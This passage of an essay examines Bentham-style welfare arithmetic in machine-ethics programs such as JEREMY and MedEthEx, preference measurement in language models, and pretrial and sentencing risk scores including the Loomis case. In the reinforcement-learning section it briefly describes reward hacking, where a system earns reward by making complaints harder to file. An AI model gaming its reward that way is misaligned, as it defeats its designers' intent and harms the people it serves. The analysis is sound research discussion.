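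Kaplow's method can also be harsher than the simple formula. If dumping waste in a river does terrible damage and few harmless activities resemble it, the best threshold for liability may be very low. Courts might then fine a factory owner even when the evidence leaves a 71 per cent chance that he dumped nothing. In the basic model a fine only moves money from one person to another, so if he is innocent and would have run his factory anyway, the mistake does not reduce total welfare. Kaplow treats prison separately because it does reduce total welfare, and he considers what follows if society cares more about wrongly punishing the innocent. But the model does not account for the owner's objection that the court is fining him while believing he is probably innocent.

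## Programs written to compute Bentham's sum

Kaplow's test and Bentham's six steps both require someone to estimate a decision's effects and then do the arithmetic. A computer can do the arithmetic. In 2005 the computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and their colleague Chris Armen presented JEREMY, a program with Bentham's first name that advises its user which action would produce the most net pleasure.

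### JEREMY

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, explain how it works. The user describes an action and names a person it affects. The user then chooses one of five descriptions of how that person would feel, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three likelihoods. JEREMY converts the descriptions into 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Once the user has done this for everyone affected by each action, it calculates

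*net pleasure of an action = sum of (pleasure × likelihood) over everyone affected*

and displays the action with the highest total, or all of them if there is a tie.

Of Bentham's seven circumstances, JEREMY uses intensity, certainty and extent, and leaves out duration, remoteness, fecundity and purity. The designers later published the formula with duration as a third factor, which makes it the same multiplication as in the noisy workshop table.

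We can fit that dispute to JEREMY's scale by dividing the intensities by four, so the owner's loss of 8 becomes −2 and each neighbour's gain of 1 becomes ¼. Over the same 30 days, with the same 50 per cent chance of quiet, the formula with duration gives −60 for the owner and 75 for the twenty neighbours. The balance is 15 in favour of closing, a quarter of the original figure.

But JEREMY's menu has no option worth ¼, so the user has to describe the neighbours' relief as either somewhat pleasurable, which counts as 1, or neither pleasurable nor displeasurable, which counts as 0.

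| | Relief entered as 1 | Relief entered as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 | −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 |
| Twenty neighbours | 20 × 1 × 0.5 = +10 | 0 |
| Total for closing | +8.4 | −1.6 |

Leaving the workshop open scores 0. If the user enters 1, four neighbours are enough to close it, compared with seventeen under the original figures. If the user enters 0, no number of neighbours is enough. In that case, the coarse scale accidentally has the same effect as a ban on adding up small benefits, the rule that would protect Jones in Scanlon's example.

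### What the user has to supply

Anderson and colleagues think an ideal program of this kind might follow Bentham's theory better than a person could, because it would do the arithmetic strictly, favour nobody and consider every possible action. The first advantage is real, but the other two depend on the user, because JEREMY compares only the actions the user describes and counts only the people the user names.

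Suppose the workshop has eleven employees, each very likely to find the closure somewhat displeasurable. Each adds −0.8 to the total, which falls from 8.4 to −0.4, so the workshop stays open. The formula does not determine whether to count the employees, their families or the customers.

The program also can't be used to decide how far ahead to count consequences. With the original figures, counting the customers the owner would lose after reopening reversed the decision. In JEREMY, counting them makes no difference, because the owner's entry is already −2 and can't go lower.

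A ruling to close the workshop may also frighten other workshop owners. If each has a small chance of being somewhat displeased, each adds −0.2, and 43 of them would be enough to keep this workshop open. How many will worry depends on the court's reasons. A ruling that any noisy workshop may have to close will frighten far more owners than a ruling against workshops without a permit. The user would have to describe the two rulings as separate actions and guess the effects of each.

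The owner may have a permit himself. Under Bentham's code, a permit that allowed the noise would have decided the case before anyone added up pleasures. In JEREMY, the permit can count only by increasing the owner's displeasure, which is already entered at the maximum value.

### Ross's duties and the problem of weighing them

The designers kept JEREMY to show that a program can follow Bentham's theory, but they rejected the theory itself. They wrote that most ethicists think it can allow violations of a person's rights, such as killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, add that the theory ignores what people deserve for their past behaviour. Courts are expected to take this into account by judging people on their own conduct.

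They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930): to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each binds us unless a stronger one overrides it.

Ross's list of duties can account for the owner's permit. If the city promised that he could work at night, the duties to keep promises and to avoid harm support his case, while the duty to do good supports the neighbours' case. But Ross offers only intuition for deciding which duty is stronger, and Anderson and colleagues point out that people could then justify whatever they wanted to do by calling the duty that supports it the most important.

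They built MedEthEx, a program that learns the priorities from cases on which experts agree. It advises on a single medical dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a score for each of three duties. Each figure in the table is the score for accepting minus the score for trying again.

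| Why the patient refuses | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-held religious belief, though an antibiotic would almost certainly save his life | −4 | −4 | +3 | Accept |
| False rumours about a drug that only eases symptoms | 0 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| Denies having the cancer that chemotherapy would slow | −2 | −2 | +2 | Try again |
| Depressed, and resigned to a facial growth that simple surgery would remove | 0 | −4 | +2 | Try again |

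Anderson and colleagues found that giving each duty a fixed weight and adding the results is an inadequate way to combine the duties. Two of the cases are enough to prove this. The weights are *h* for avoiding harm, *g* for doing good and *a* for autonomy.

1. Accepting the religious refusal requires 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*g*.
2. Trying again with the cancer patient requires 2*h* + 2*g* > 2*a*, which means that 4*h* + 4*g* > 4*a*.
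3. Together these give 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible if autonomy has any positive weight.

A weighted sum could match all four answers if a fully autonomous refusal had a much higher score, say 10 instead of 2. But then the other duties could almost never outweigh the refusal.

MedEthEx uses a different method, inductive logic programming, which searches for if–then rules that fit all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. From these four cases it produced a principle that covers all eighteen possible versions of the dilemma. Under this principle, the doctor should try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. A fully autonomous refusal therefore stands even if the patient will die. This works much like one of Nozick's side constraints, although nobody wrote it into the program as a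 right.

The success is narrow because all the harms and benefits fall on the same patient. The program never has to decide whether a gain to one person makes up for a loss to another, which is the main difficulty in the workshop dispute. The designers also left the duty of justice out of the medical dilemma. They chose medicine partly because experts in medical ethics agree more than experts in other fields, and they wrote that a program can learn a principle only as far as experts agree on the cases. Neighbours and workshop owners would probably disagree about which experts to ask.

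### Rewards that a system learns to maximise

JEREMY's user types in every pleasure and pain. In *AI safety engineering through introduction of self-reference into felicific calculus*, Majot and Yampolskiy suggest that artificial agents could use Bentham's calculus as their ethical system, and propose synthetic pain, pleasure and empathy to make the calculations easier. An agent with its own pain signal would have a number to start from, but someone would still have to decide how much of that signal corresponds to a workshop owner's month without income, so Robbins's doubts about comparing two people's welfare apply here too.

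Many systems already have a signal that resembles pleasure. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to choose the actions that bring the most total reward. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that such a program reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian. Reward takes the place of pleasure, and the right action is the one that leads to the most reward in the long run.

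The comparison holds for maximising, but it misses a difference in what is added up. A reinforcement learner adds up its own rewards over time, whereas Bentham's sixth step adds across people. Roff mentions someone who jumps a queue because it will bring him more pleasure. That is selfish rather than utilitarian, because a utilitarian would count the delay to everyone behind him. A reinforcement learner adds across people as Bentham does only if its designer includes other people's interests in the reward.

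Suppose a designer trains a system to handle noise complaints. For each day a workshop is closed, the reward is 1 for every neighbour who gets quiet, minus 8 for the owner. With twenty neighbours and a 50 per cent chance of quiet, the expected reward is 2 a day, or 60 over 30 days, as in the original table. If the designer forgets to include the owner's loss, the expected reward over 30 days is 300. The system would learn to close workshops in both cases, so nobody could tell from this one decision which reward it had.

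A system that learns poses a danger that JEREMY doesn't. If the designer measures quiet by the number of complaints, the system can earn the same reward by making it harder to complain. Engineers call this reward hacking. Roff argues that it and several other problems in AI safety are old objections to utilitarianism in a new form.

Roff suggests looking to constraints on what a system may do. If the designer adds a constraint as a penalty, a large enough gain can outweigh it. Suppose the designer wants every owner to have a hearing and subtracts 100 from the reward for closing a workshop without one. With twenty neighbours, the penalty is larger than the gain of 60, so the system holds a hearing. With forty neighbours, the gain is 360, so the system closes the workshop without a hearing. To give the owner a right to a hearing, the designer would have to remove closure without a hearing from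 the list of possible actions.

### Preferences measured in language models

Aggregation can also enter software without anyone writing a formula or specifying a reward for it. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually trained further to give helpful answers. This training may give it regular tendencies to choose some outcomes over others. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure these tendencies in 23 models.

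They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only the answers A and B. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, since some models tend to pick the same letter when they have no clear preference. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ²*, and the chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

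*P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))*

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The larger models' preferences were highly consistent. A model is inconsistent if, for example, it prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10, and $10 to a kayak. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed such a cycle. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

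Preferences can be consistent without being fair. Mazeika and colleagues measured how GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, ranked different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This violates Bentham's rule that everybody counts for one, and nobody for more than one.

The preferences also depart from Bentham in how they add up lives. The utility of *N* lives from one country closely followed the curve

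*U(N) = a × ln(N) + b*

so going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. Suppose a model that maximised this quantity had to choose between saving ten people for certain and a coin toss that saves a hundred or only one. It would be indifferent, since ln(10) is exactly halfway between ln(1) and ln(100). A Benthamite who valued each life equally would take the coin toss, which saves 50.5 people on average. So even if training gives a model something like a utility function, the function need not be a sum over people.

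Mazeika and colleagues also showed that further training can change the preferences. They simulated a citizens' assembly with no real citizens, in which another language model played six Americans for each question, using profiles based on census data. They then trained a small model to match the assembly's votes, and its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Such training gives developers some control over what a model prefers, but someone has to choose who the assembly represents.

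### How far to trust the measurements

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the unequal values placed on lives came from how the question was asked. They had GPT-4o compare eleven countries in pairs, using two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, its answers favoured some countries over others, as before. On a five-point scale with a neutral answer, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

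This seriously weakens the claim that GPT-4o has a deep preference for Japanese lives, but it doesn't explain the first result away. Khan and colleagues also compared each pair in both directions, so a habit of choosing the first option would have cancelled out, and a ranking still appeared. The model's answers seem to favor some nationalities only when it has no neutral option. Whether that matters depends on whether the use allows a neutral answer. A judge can reply that nationality is irrelevant, but a program that must rank patients for scarce treatment can't.

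Khan and colleagues tested other changes of format in an opinion survey. Reversing the order of the answer choices, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities they measured hardly changed when they translated the questions or relabelled the options, but every version still forced a choice between two outcomes.

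The forced-choice question is also limited in cases like the sheriff's because it compares states of the world, not actions. A model might choose a world where one innocent person dies over a world where eight people die in a riot, and still refuse to help a sheriff forge the evidence. A ranking of outcomes can't reveal this refusal because, like Bentham's sum, it leaves out who does the harm.

Tests of newer models have confirmed the consistency and raised more doubts about what it means. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. But further experiments found a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so the outcomes a model ranks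 highest may not be the ones it will work for.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred a model's preferences from its choices between actions with uncertain results. These inferred preferences described the model's later actions substantially better than its stated preferences did. This is a reason to test whether a model would sacrifice one person for many by giving it cases to decide, and not just by asking what it values. The cases would have to vary the number of people who benefit while keeping the one person's claim fixed, to show whether any number changes the model's answer.

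### Filling in the figures automatically

Language models could also do the work that JEREMY leaves to its user. Several research systems already turn a person's description of what he wants into numbers that another program acts on. A court could collect statements from the owner and his neighbours, have a model convert them into intensities, and use a formula to calculate the sum.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single stable utility, measured in dollars, could have produced a model's average judgments, and finds that the judgments are not self-consistent. Consistency is a modest requirement. If a model rates a quiet street as worth $40 a month more than a noisy one, and trees on a quiet street as worth another $30, it should rate the quiet street with trees as worth $70 more than the noisy one. If it gives $50, the result of the calculation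 will depend on which question the court asks.

A written formula always produces the same total from the same entries, and the owner can check the multiplication himself. But whoever makes the entries, whether a clerk or a language model, decides most of the case, and the owner is more likely to dispute those entries than the multiplication. He will want to know why his loss is −2 and his neighbours' relief is 1, why his employees are missing, and whether his permit was considered.

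## Algorithms that advise on release before trial

American courts already use numbers from software at the short hearing soon after an arrest where a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), judges ordinarily give the most weight to the risk that the defendant will not come back to court and the risk that he will commit a new crime before the case ends. No court has found him guilty, so there is wide agreement that he should stay out of jail unless these risks are high enough.

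The law does not fix how high a defendant's risk must be to justify detention. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed the government to jail a defendant to prevent future crimes when its interest in safety outweighs his interest in liberty. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), the legal scholars Stevenson and Mayson read this as a cost-benefit test in which detention must prevent more harm than it causes. On this reading, American judges apply something close to Bentham's standard to individual defendants. Almost 500,000 people are in American jails awaiting trial on any given day.

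### Predicting what jailed defendants would have done

In "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues asked whether a program could choose which defendants to release better than judges could. They trained one on the records of several hundred thousand defendants in New York City. It used a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to predict whether he would miss a court date, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

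A jailed defendant can't miss court, so nobody learns what he would have done if released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that researchers can compare a prediction about him only with the judge's decision.

Kleinberg and colleagues could get around part of the problem because New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that out of 100 defendants, lenient judges release 90, of whom 18 miss court, while strict judges release 80, of whom 15 miss court. The researchers have the program pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judges' 90, and count those ten as jailed. All ten were in fact released, so there is a record of whether they came to court. If seven of them missed court, only 11 of the remaining 80 did. The program would then have jailed as many people as the strict judges,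 with four fewer people missing court.

This comparison tests only which additional defendants to jail. To assess a policy that would also free some of the people whom judges jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved, using released defendants with similar records. The estimates could be too optimistic if judges had noticed warning signs that are not in the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom. The researchers tested for this and concluded that large gains remained.

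The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* puts the gains at either 24.7 per cent fewer missed court dates with the same number of people in jail, or about 42 per cent fewer people in jail with no more missed dates. Other offences fell by only 11.1 per cent, although people often quote the first figure as a fall in crime of about 25 per cent. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the authors, has since said that the judges erred by releasing many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. The review *Man and machine* (2026) adds that judges who jail more people don't give priority to the riskiest.

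Suppose judges jail 250 of every 1,000 defendants, and 100 of those released miss court. The program could either cut the missed dates to about 75 or cut the number jailed to about 145. The first option avoids 25 missed dates and the second avoids 105 jailings, so the second is better if jailing someone does more than about a quarter as much harm as a missed court date. Weeks in jail surely do, but that is a judgement about harm, which the New York data don't measure.

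### The detention threshold

The same judgement decides each single case. Releasing a defendant has an expected harm equal to the risk multiplied by the harm of the offence. Detaining him has a certain harm. The calculus therefore favours jail when

*risk > harm of detention ÷ harm of the offence*

If the offence would do 100 units of harm and detention does 20, the threshold is 0.2, and a court should jail a defendant whose risk is 0.4. If detention does 60 units of harm, the threshold is 0.6, and the court should release the same defendant. A county that buys a risk score and labels everyone above some number "high risk" has in effect decided how harmful it is to take away a person's liberty, compared with the harm of the offence, often without discussing it.

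Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, write the rule for a whole detention policy:

*utility = violent crimes prevented − c × people detained*

Here *c* is the harm of one detention, measured in prevented crimes, and jailing everyone whose risk is above *c* gives the highest utility. The formula treats all violent crimes as equally bad and detention as equally harmful for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that the mathematics could allow for differences, but that the harm in each case is often hard to estimate.

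Using a single *c* for every defendant ignores differences in how much jail harms each of them, which is the part of individualised judgement that Bentham's calculus handles best. One defendant may have savings and nobody to support, so that jail does him 20 units of harm. Another may lose her job and her flat, and suffer 60 units. If both have a risk of 0.4, Bentham's procedure calls for jailing him and releasing her, but under a uniform threshold of 0.2 both go to jail. A judge could find out about the job and the flat by asking.

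The threshold also depends on whether detention counts as a harm to everyone detained. Researchers who evaluate risk scores often count a detention as a mistake only if the defendant would have behaved well. The harm of detention is then multiplied by the chance that he would have behaved, as in Kaplan's formula for verdicts, which makes the expected harm smaller. With 60 units for detention, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 60 ÷ 160, or 0.375, and the defendant with a risk of 0.4 goes to jail instead of being released. Bentham counted the pain of guilty thieves, so he would also have to count the pain of a month in a cell for someone awaiting trial, whatever that person might have done outside.

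Suppose the court can order monitoring as well as detain or release a defendant, and that monitoring does 5 units of harm and prevents half of the offences. If an offence does 100 units of harm and detention does 20, monitoring is better than plain release when the risk of an offence is above 0.1, and detention is better than monitoring only when the risk is above 0.3. A court that compares only detention and release should therefore detain a defendant with a risk of 0.25, even though monitoring would do less expected harm.

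### How much is a month of liberty worth?

Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure the harms directly. On UVA Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a podcast, Stevenson described the survey's steps.

1. Respondents listed what would be hard about being in jail, and what would be hard about being the victim of a crime.
2. They chose between a month in jail and being the victim of a burglary.
3. The survey changed the length of the jail term in response to their answer and asked again.
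4. They stated how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the burglary.

The survey also asked about robbery and serious assault. The middle column below gives the median answers, and the last column shows what they imply.

| Crime | Time in jail that is equally bad | Crimes that 30 days' detention must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 day | 30 |
| Robbery | 3 days | 10 |
| Serious assault | 1 month | 1 |

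To justify a month in jail, then, a court would have to be certain that the defendant would otherwise commit a serious assault. Two weeks in jail would require a 50 per cent chance of an assault within those two weeks. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of a widely used risk score in which the highest-risk group had only a 2.5 per cent chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month. Jailing forty such people for a month each would prevent about one violent offence. Stevenson and Mayson calculate in The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* that this does forty times as much harm as it prevents. Shorter detention is no easier to justify if the risk is spread evenly over the month. Three days in jail would require a 10 per cent risk of assault, but the group's risk over three days is about 0.25 per cent.

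Nearly a third of the respondents said that they or someone they loved had been behind bars, and their median answers were almost the same as everyone else's, so the respondents were not merely guessing about jail. Answers also hardly varied with race, sex or social class. Bambauer and Roth (2021) used a similar survey to study punishments, and their first results suggest that some crimes routinely bring sentences far out of proportion to the harm done.

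Bentham's calculus adds up everyone's pains, so a median doesn't quite fit it. Suppose three people say that an assault is as bad as 10, 30 and 300 days in jail, respectively. The median is 30 days. The average is 113 days if we assume that a day in jail is equally bad for all three people, but 22 days if we assume instead that an assault is equally bad for all three. The survey avoids putting harms into money, but it still has Robbins's problem of comparing one person's feelings with another's.

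Respondents also can't usefully say how many days in jail would be as bad as being murdered. Suppose we count a killing as 50 years in jail and assume that one violent offence in a hundred is a killing. The average violent offence is then as bad as about 210 days in jail, and the risk needed to justify a month's detention falls to about 14 per cent. Counting offences that never lead to an arrest would raise the risk in the top group above 2.5 per cent, but probably not to 14. The survey leaves out public costs and the fear caused by crime, which Bentham thought important. Stevenson and Mayson expect such effects on both sides, since jailing people also frightens communities and costs money.

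If these figures are roughly right, judges who jail people from the top group must be giving a defendant's suffering a fraction of the weight they give a victim's, about one fortieth by the survey's numbers. Stevenson and Mayson think this is the most likely explanation for current practice. They worded their questions in the first person because they feared that respondents asked about a stranger in jail would assume he deserved to be there. Bentham's rule that everybody counts for one would keep nearly all of these people out of jail.

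### The cost of fairness constraints

Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied what happens when a detention policy must also treat racial groups equally. They took the records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, modelled each person's risk of violent crime without using race, and worked out whom a court would detain if it jailed the riskiest 30 per cent. A single threshold for everyone would jail 40 per cent of the black defendants and 18 per cent of the white ones, largely because the black defendants more often had earlier arrests. They then imposed three fairness rules, one at a time, while keeping the total in jail the same.

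| Rule | What must be equal for both races | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of defendants detained | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | Share detained among those who would not commit a violent crime | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | Share detained among those with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

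The increases come from detaining some lower-risk defendants in place of higher-risk ones. If a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants under statistical parity, about 51 of the 300 are people it would have released under the single threshold, and it releases 51 higher-risk people in their place.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the way to satisfy statistical parity or predictive equality with the least loss of utility is to set a separate threshold for each race. A court might jail black defendants whose risk is above 0.2 and white defendants whose risk is above 0.1. It would then jail a white defendant with a risk of 0.15 and release a black defendant with the same risk. This removes an inequality between groups by making an individual's race decide his case. A single threshold holds everyone to the same standard but leaves the inequality between groups.

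Two of the study's assumptions may make the conflict look sharper than it is. The model predicts violent crime over two years, whereas detention before trial usually prevents crime for a much shorter time. The researchers also fixed the share of defendants jailed at 30 per cent, to match the share that an existing score rated medium or high risk. If a court used a threshold as high as the survey implies, it would jail hardly anyone of either race, and both detention rates would be close to zero without any fairness rule. Much of the conflict in Broward County therefore depends on the prior decision to jail 30 per cent of defendants.

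### What judges did with the scores

The results so far are hypothetical, but one early test in courts was encouraging. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an experiment in Virginia that randomly assigned some pretrial agencies to adopt supervision guidelines based on a risk score. Defendants in those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released, and those released were on average less risky than the people other agencies released.

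In 2011 Kentucky made risk scores a compulsory part of the bail decision, with disappointing results. Stevenson's "Assessing Risk Assessment in Action" (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly. Even this effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes increased a little along with the releases. After allowing for different trends in different parts of the state, Stevenson found no change in racial gaps in detention.

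The most careful test is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a score called the Public Safety Assessment. The score uses a defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history to estimate the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a recommendation of either release on a promise to return or cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses the first 1,891 cases, about 40 per cent of the trial's total.

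| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Release | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it slightly more often, in 75.5 per cent of cases instead of 69.9. But the share of defendants who got cash bail stayed almost the same, at about 25 per cent.

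Random assignment also lets the researchers compare mistakes without knowing what defendants given cash bail would have done without it. If chance alone divides 2,000 defendants into two groups of 1,000, each group should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released, though nobody knows that number. If the judge releases 600 of these people in one group and 620 in the other, he has imposed needless bail on about 20 fewer people in the second group. Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method and found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions for any of the three risks.

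They also asked what would have happened if the court had followed the recommendations. They could calculate only a range, because when the judge set bail and the formula recommended release, nobody saw how the defendant would have behaved under the formula's recommendation. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the two ends of the range come from assuming that all of these defendants would have behaved badly and that all would have behaved well.

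The range is still informative, because the formula was usually harsher than the judge. Among the cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, he released 195 people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and their behaviour is on record. Suppose 20 of them committed a new violent crime, about twice the rate in the trial as a whole. The formula would have imposed needless bail on the other 175. It would have spared at most 89 people needless bail, those for whom the judge set bail and the formula recommended release. Following the formula would then have meant at least 86 more needless bail orders. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found that the formula alone would impose substantially more needless bail than the judge, especially on non-white defendants.

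How the judge and the formula compare depends on the weight given to each mistake. For missed court dates, the data show the judge doing better if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. For violent crime, they show the judge doing better if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who turns violent. Below these thresholds, the data do not show which does better, and they do not show the formula doing better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

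Ben-Michael and colleagues then gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose. Its choices were also harsher than the judge's and would have led to more needless bail. A stronger model might weigh the facts better, but it would still have only the information on the form, whereas the judge saw the defendant in person.

The trial doesn't refute the New York study. The Public Safety Assessment is a short checklist, while the New York program was trained on a huge number of local cases, and Dane County's judge may be better than most. But the trial shows that much of a prediction's potential benefit can be lost when a judge makes the decision. *Man and machine*, which reviews the research up to 2026, reports that such tools have at most modest effects on judges' decisions before trial and at sentencing.

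Part of the reason may be that judges have more to fear from wrongly releasing a defendant than from wrongly jailing one. If a released defendant commits a terrible crime, the newspapers report it and the judge may lose his job, but nobody finds out when a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. An article from the Minneapolis Fed, *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*, notes that this imbalance may push officials toward harshness. It quotes the researcher Albright, who argues that algorithms can affect decisions through their recommendations as well as their predictions. Better predictions alone would not change what a judge has to fear, but an official recommendation to release might protect him from some of the blame, even if it contained nothing he did not already know.

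### Jail for other people's safety

Many people would reject the calculation altogether. Stevenson and Mayson expect some readers to answer "None!" when asked how many people a state may lock up to prevent one future crime, at least if those people are responsible adults. Tribe took a similar view in 1970. On this view, a court that jails forty people to stop one of them from committing a crime is using the other thirty-nine for the benefit of strangers, which is the objection behind the separateness of persons. Hart's argument about fair opportunity also supports this objection. A defendant can avoid punishment by obeying the law, but he can't avoid preventive detention by deciding to obey it, because the court detains him before he has had the chance.

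Stevenson and Mayson reply that governments already detain people to prevent harm, as in quarantines and psychiatric hospitals, and that it is hard to imagine a government that never did. They take current law as given and ask what it would require if courts applied it honestly. This is a strong argument against present practice, but it protects defendants only while predictions are poor. If a program could identify people with a 90 per cent chance of committing a serious assault within two weeks, the survey's figures would support jailing them for that time, including the one in ten who would not have committed one.

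In *Taming Dangerousness*, Baughman (2024) argues for firmer protection through a distinct right to liberty before trial. Baughman also argues that liberty and safety do not conflict, because neglecting this right has made crime more likely. If that is true, even the calculus has overstated the benefits of detention. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out such long-term effects. But the right is most useful to a defendant when liberty and safety do conflict, and in those cases its supporters have to accept some crimes that detention would have prevented.

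Defenders of risk scores argue instead that human judges predict too. A judge who sets high bail because a defendant "looks like trouble" is also jailing him for what he might do, based on experience with other people. The judge may not even look closely. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a study of British bail decisions in which a few cues, considered in a fixed order, were enough to model the courts' decisions. It also describes courts that used to set bail for minor offences by a rigid schedule, which kept many poor defendants in jail because they could not pay. A score that ignores wealth is an improvement on such a schedule.

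The answer succeeds against anyone who objects to algorithms but accepts judges. It doesn't address the objection to preventive detention itself, since a practice does not become fair because officials have long followed it. It also overlooks what a defendant can tell the judge at the hearing. If he says that he starts a new job on Monday and that his sister will drive him to court, he has given a reason to think he will come back. His score on the Public Safety Assessment would not change, because it depends only on his age and record.

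Bentham demanded that the public compensate people whose posts were abolished, which suggests a partial remedy. A defendant in preventive detention also suffers a loss for everyone else's benefit, and the Supreme Court holds that his detention is not a punishment. If the government paid detainees $200 a day, jailing forty people for a month to prevent one violent offence would cost $240,000. A county that had to pay this would have good reason to ask whether monitoring or a lift to court would be enough.

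## A sentence informed by a risk score

A judge setting bail mainly considers what a defendant might do before trial, while a sentencing judge must decide what sentence to give a convicted person for something he has already done. In some American states, the sentencing judge also sees a risk score. The best-known ruling on this practice is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

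### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he drove it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped three other charges, including recklessly endangering safety, on terms that let the judge consider them.

The judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe. Based on an interview and the offender's criminal file, the program rates three risks from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, any new offence, and a violent offence. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning not to use the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway, and the judge told Loomis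 that he had been identified through COMPAS as "an individual who is at high risk to the community".

The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his history under supervision and the scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years. The judge also thought that Loomis was lying about the shooting, and counted the shooting heavily against him. No jury had convicted Loomis of it, but the evidence concerned what he had done, and his lawyer could argue about it in court.

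Loomis appealed on the ground that using COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He complained in part that the method was secret, since Northpointe treats the weight it gives to each answer as a trade secret. The court replied that Loomis could check the answers, because his report listed 21 of them, including twelve earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Checking them would have let him correct a mistake, but not argue that the program gives arrests too much weight.

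The judges knew little more than he did. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they had refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief, then repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She also cited a 2014 study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS did. If that is right, a state could replace COMPAS with a short, published formula and lose very little accuracy.

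Loomis also complained that his sentence was based on a score built from group data instead of on him as an individual. The court agreed this would have been a serious problem if the score had determined the sentence. But it thought a judge who weighs a score along with everything else has more complete information and can better fit the sentence to the person.

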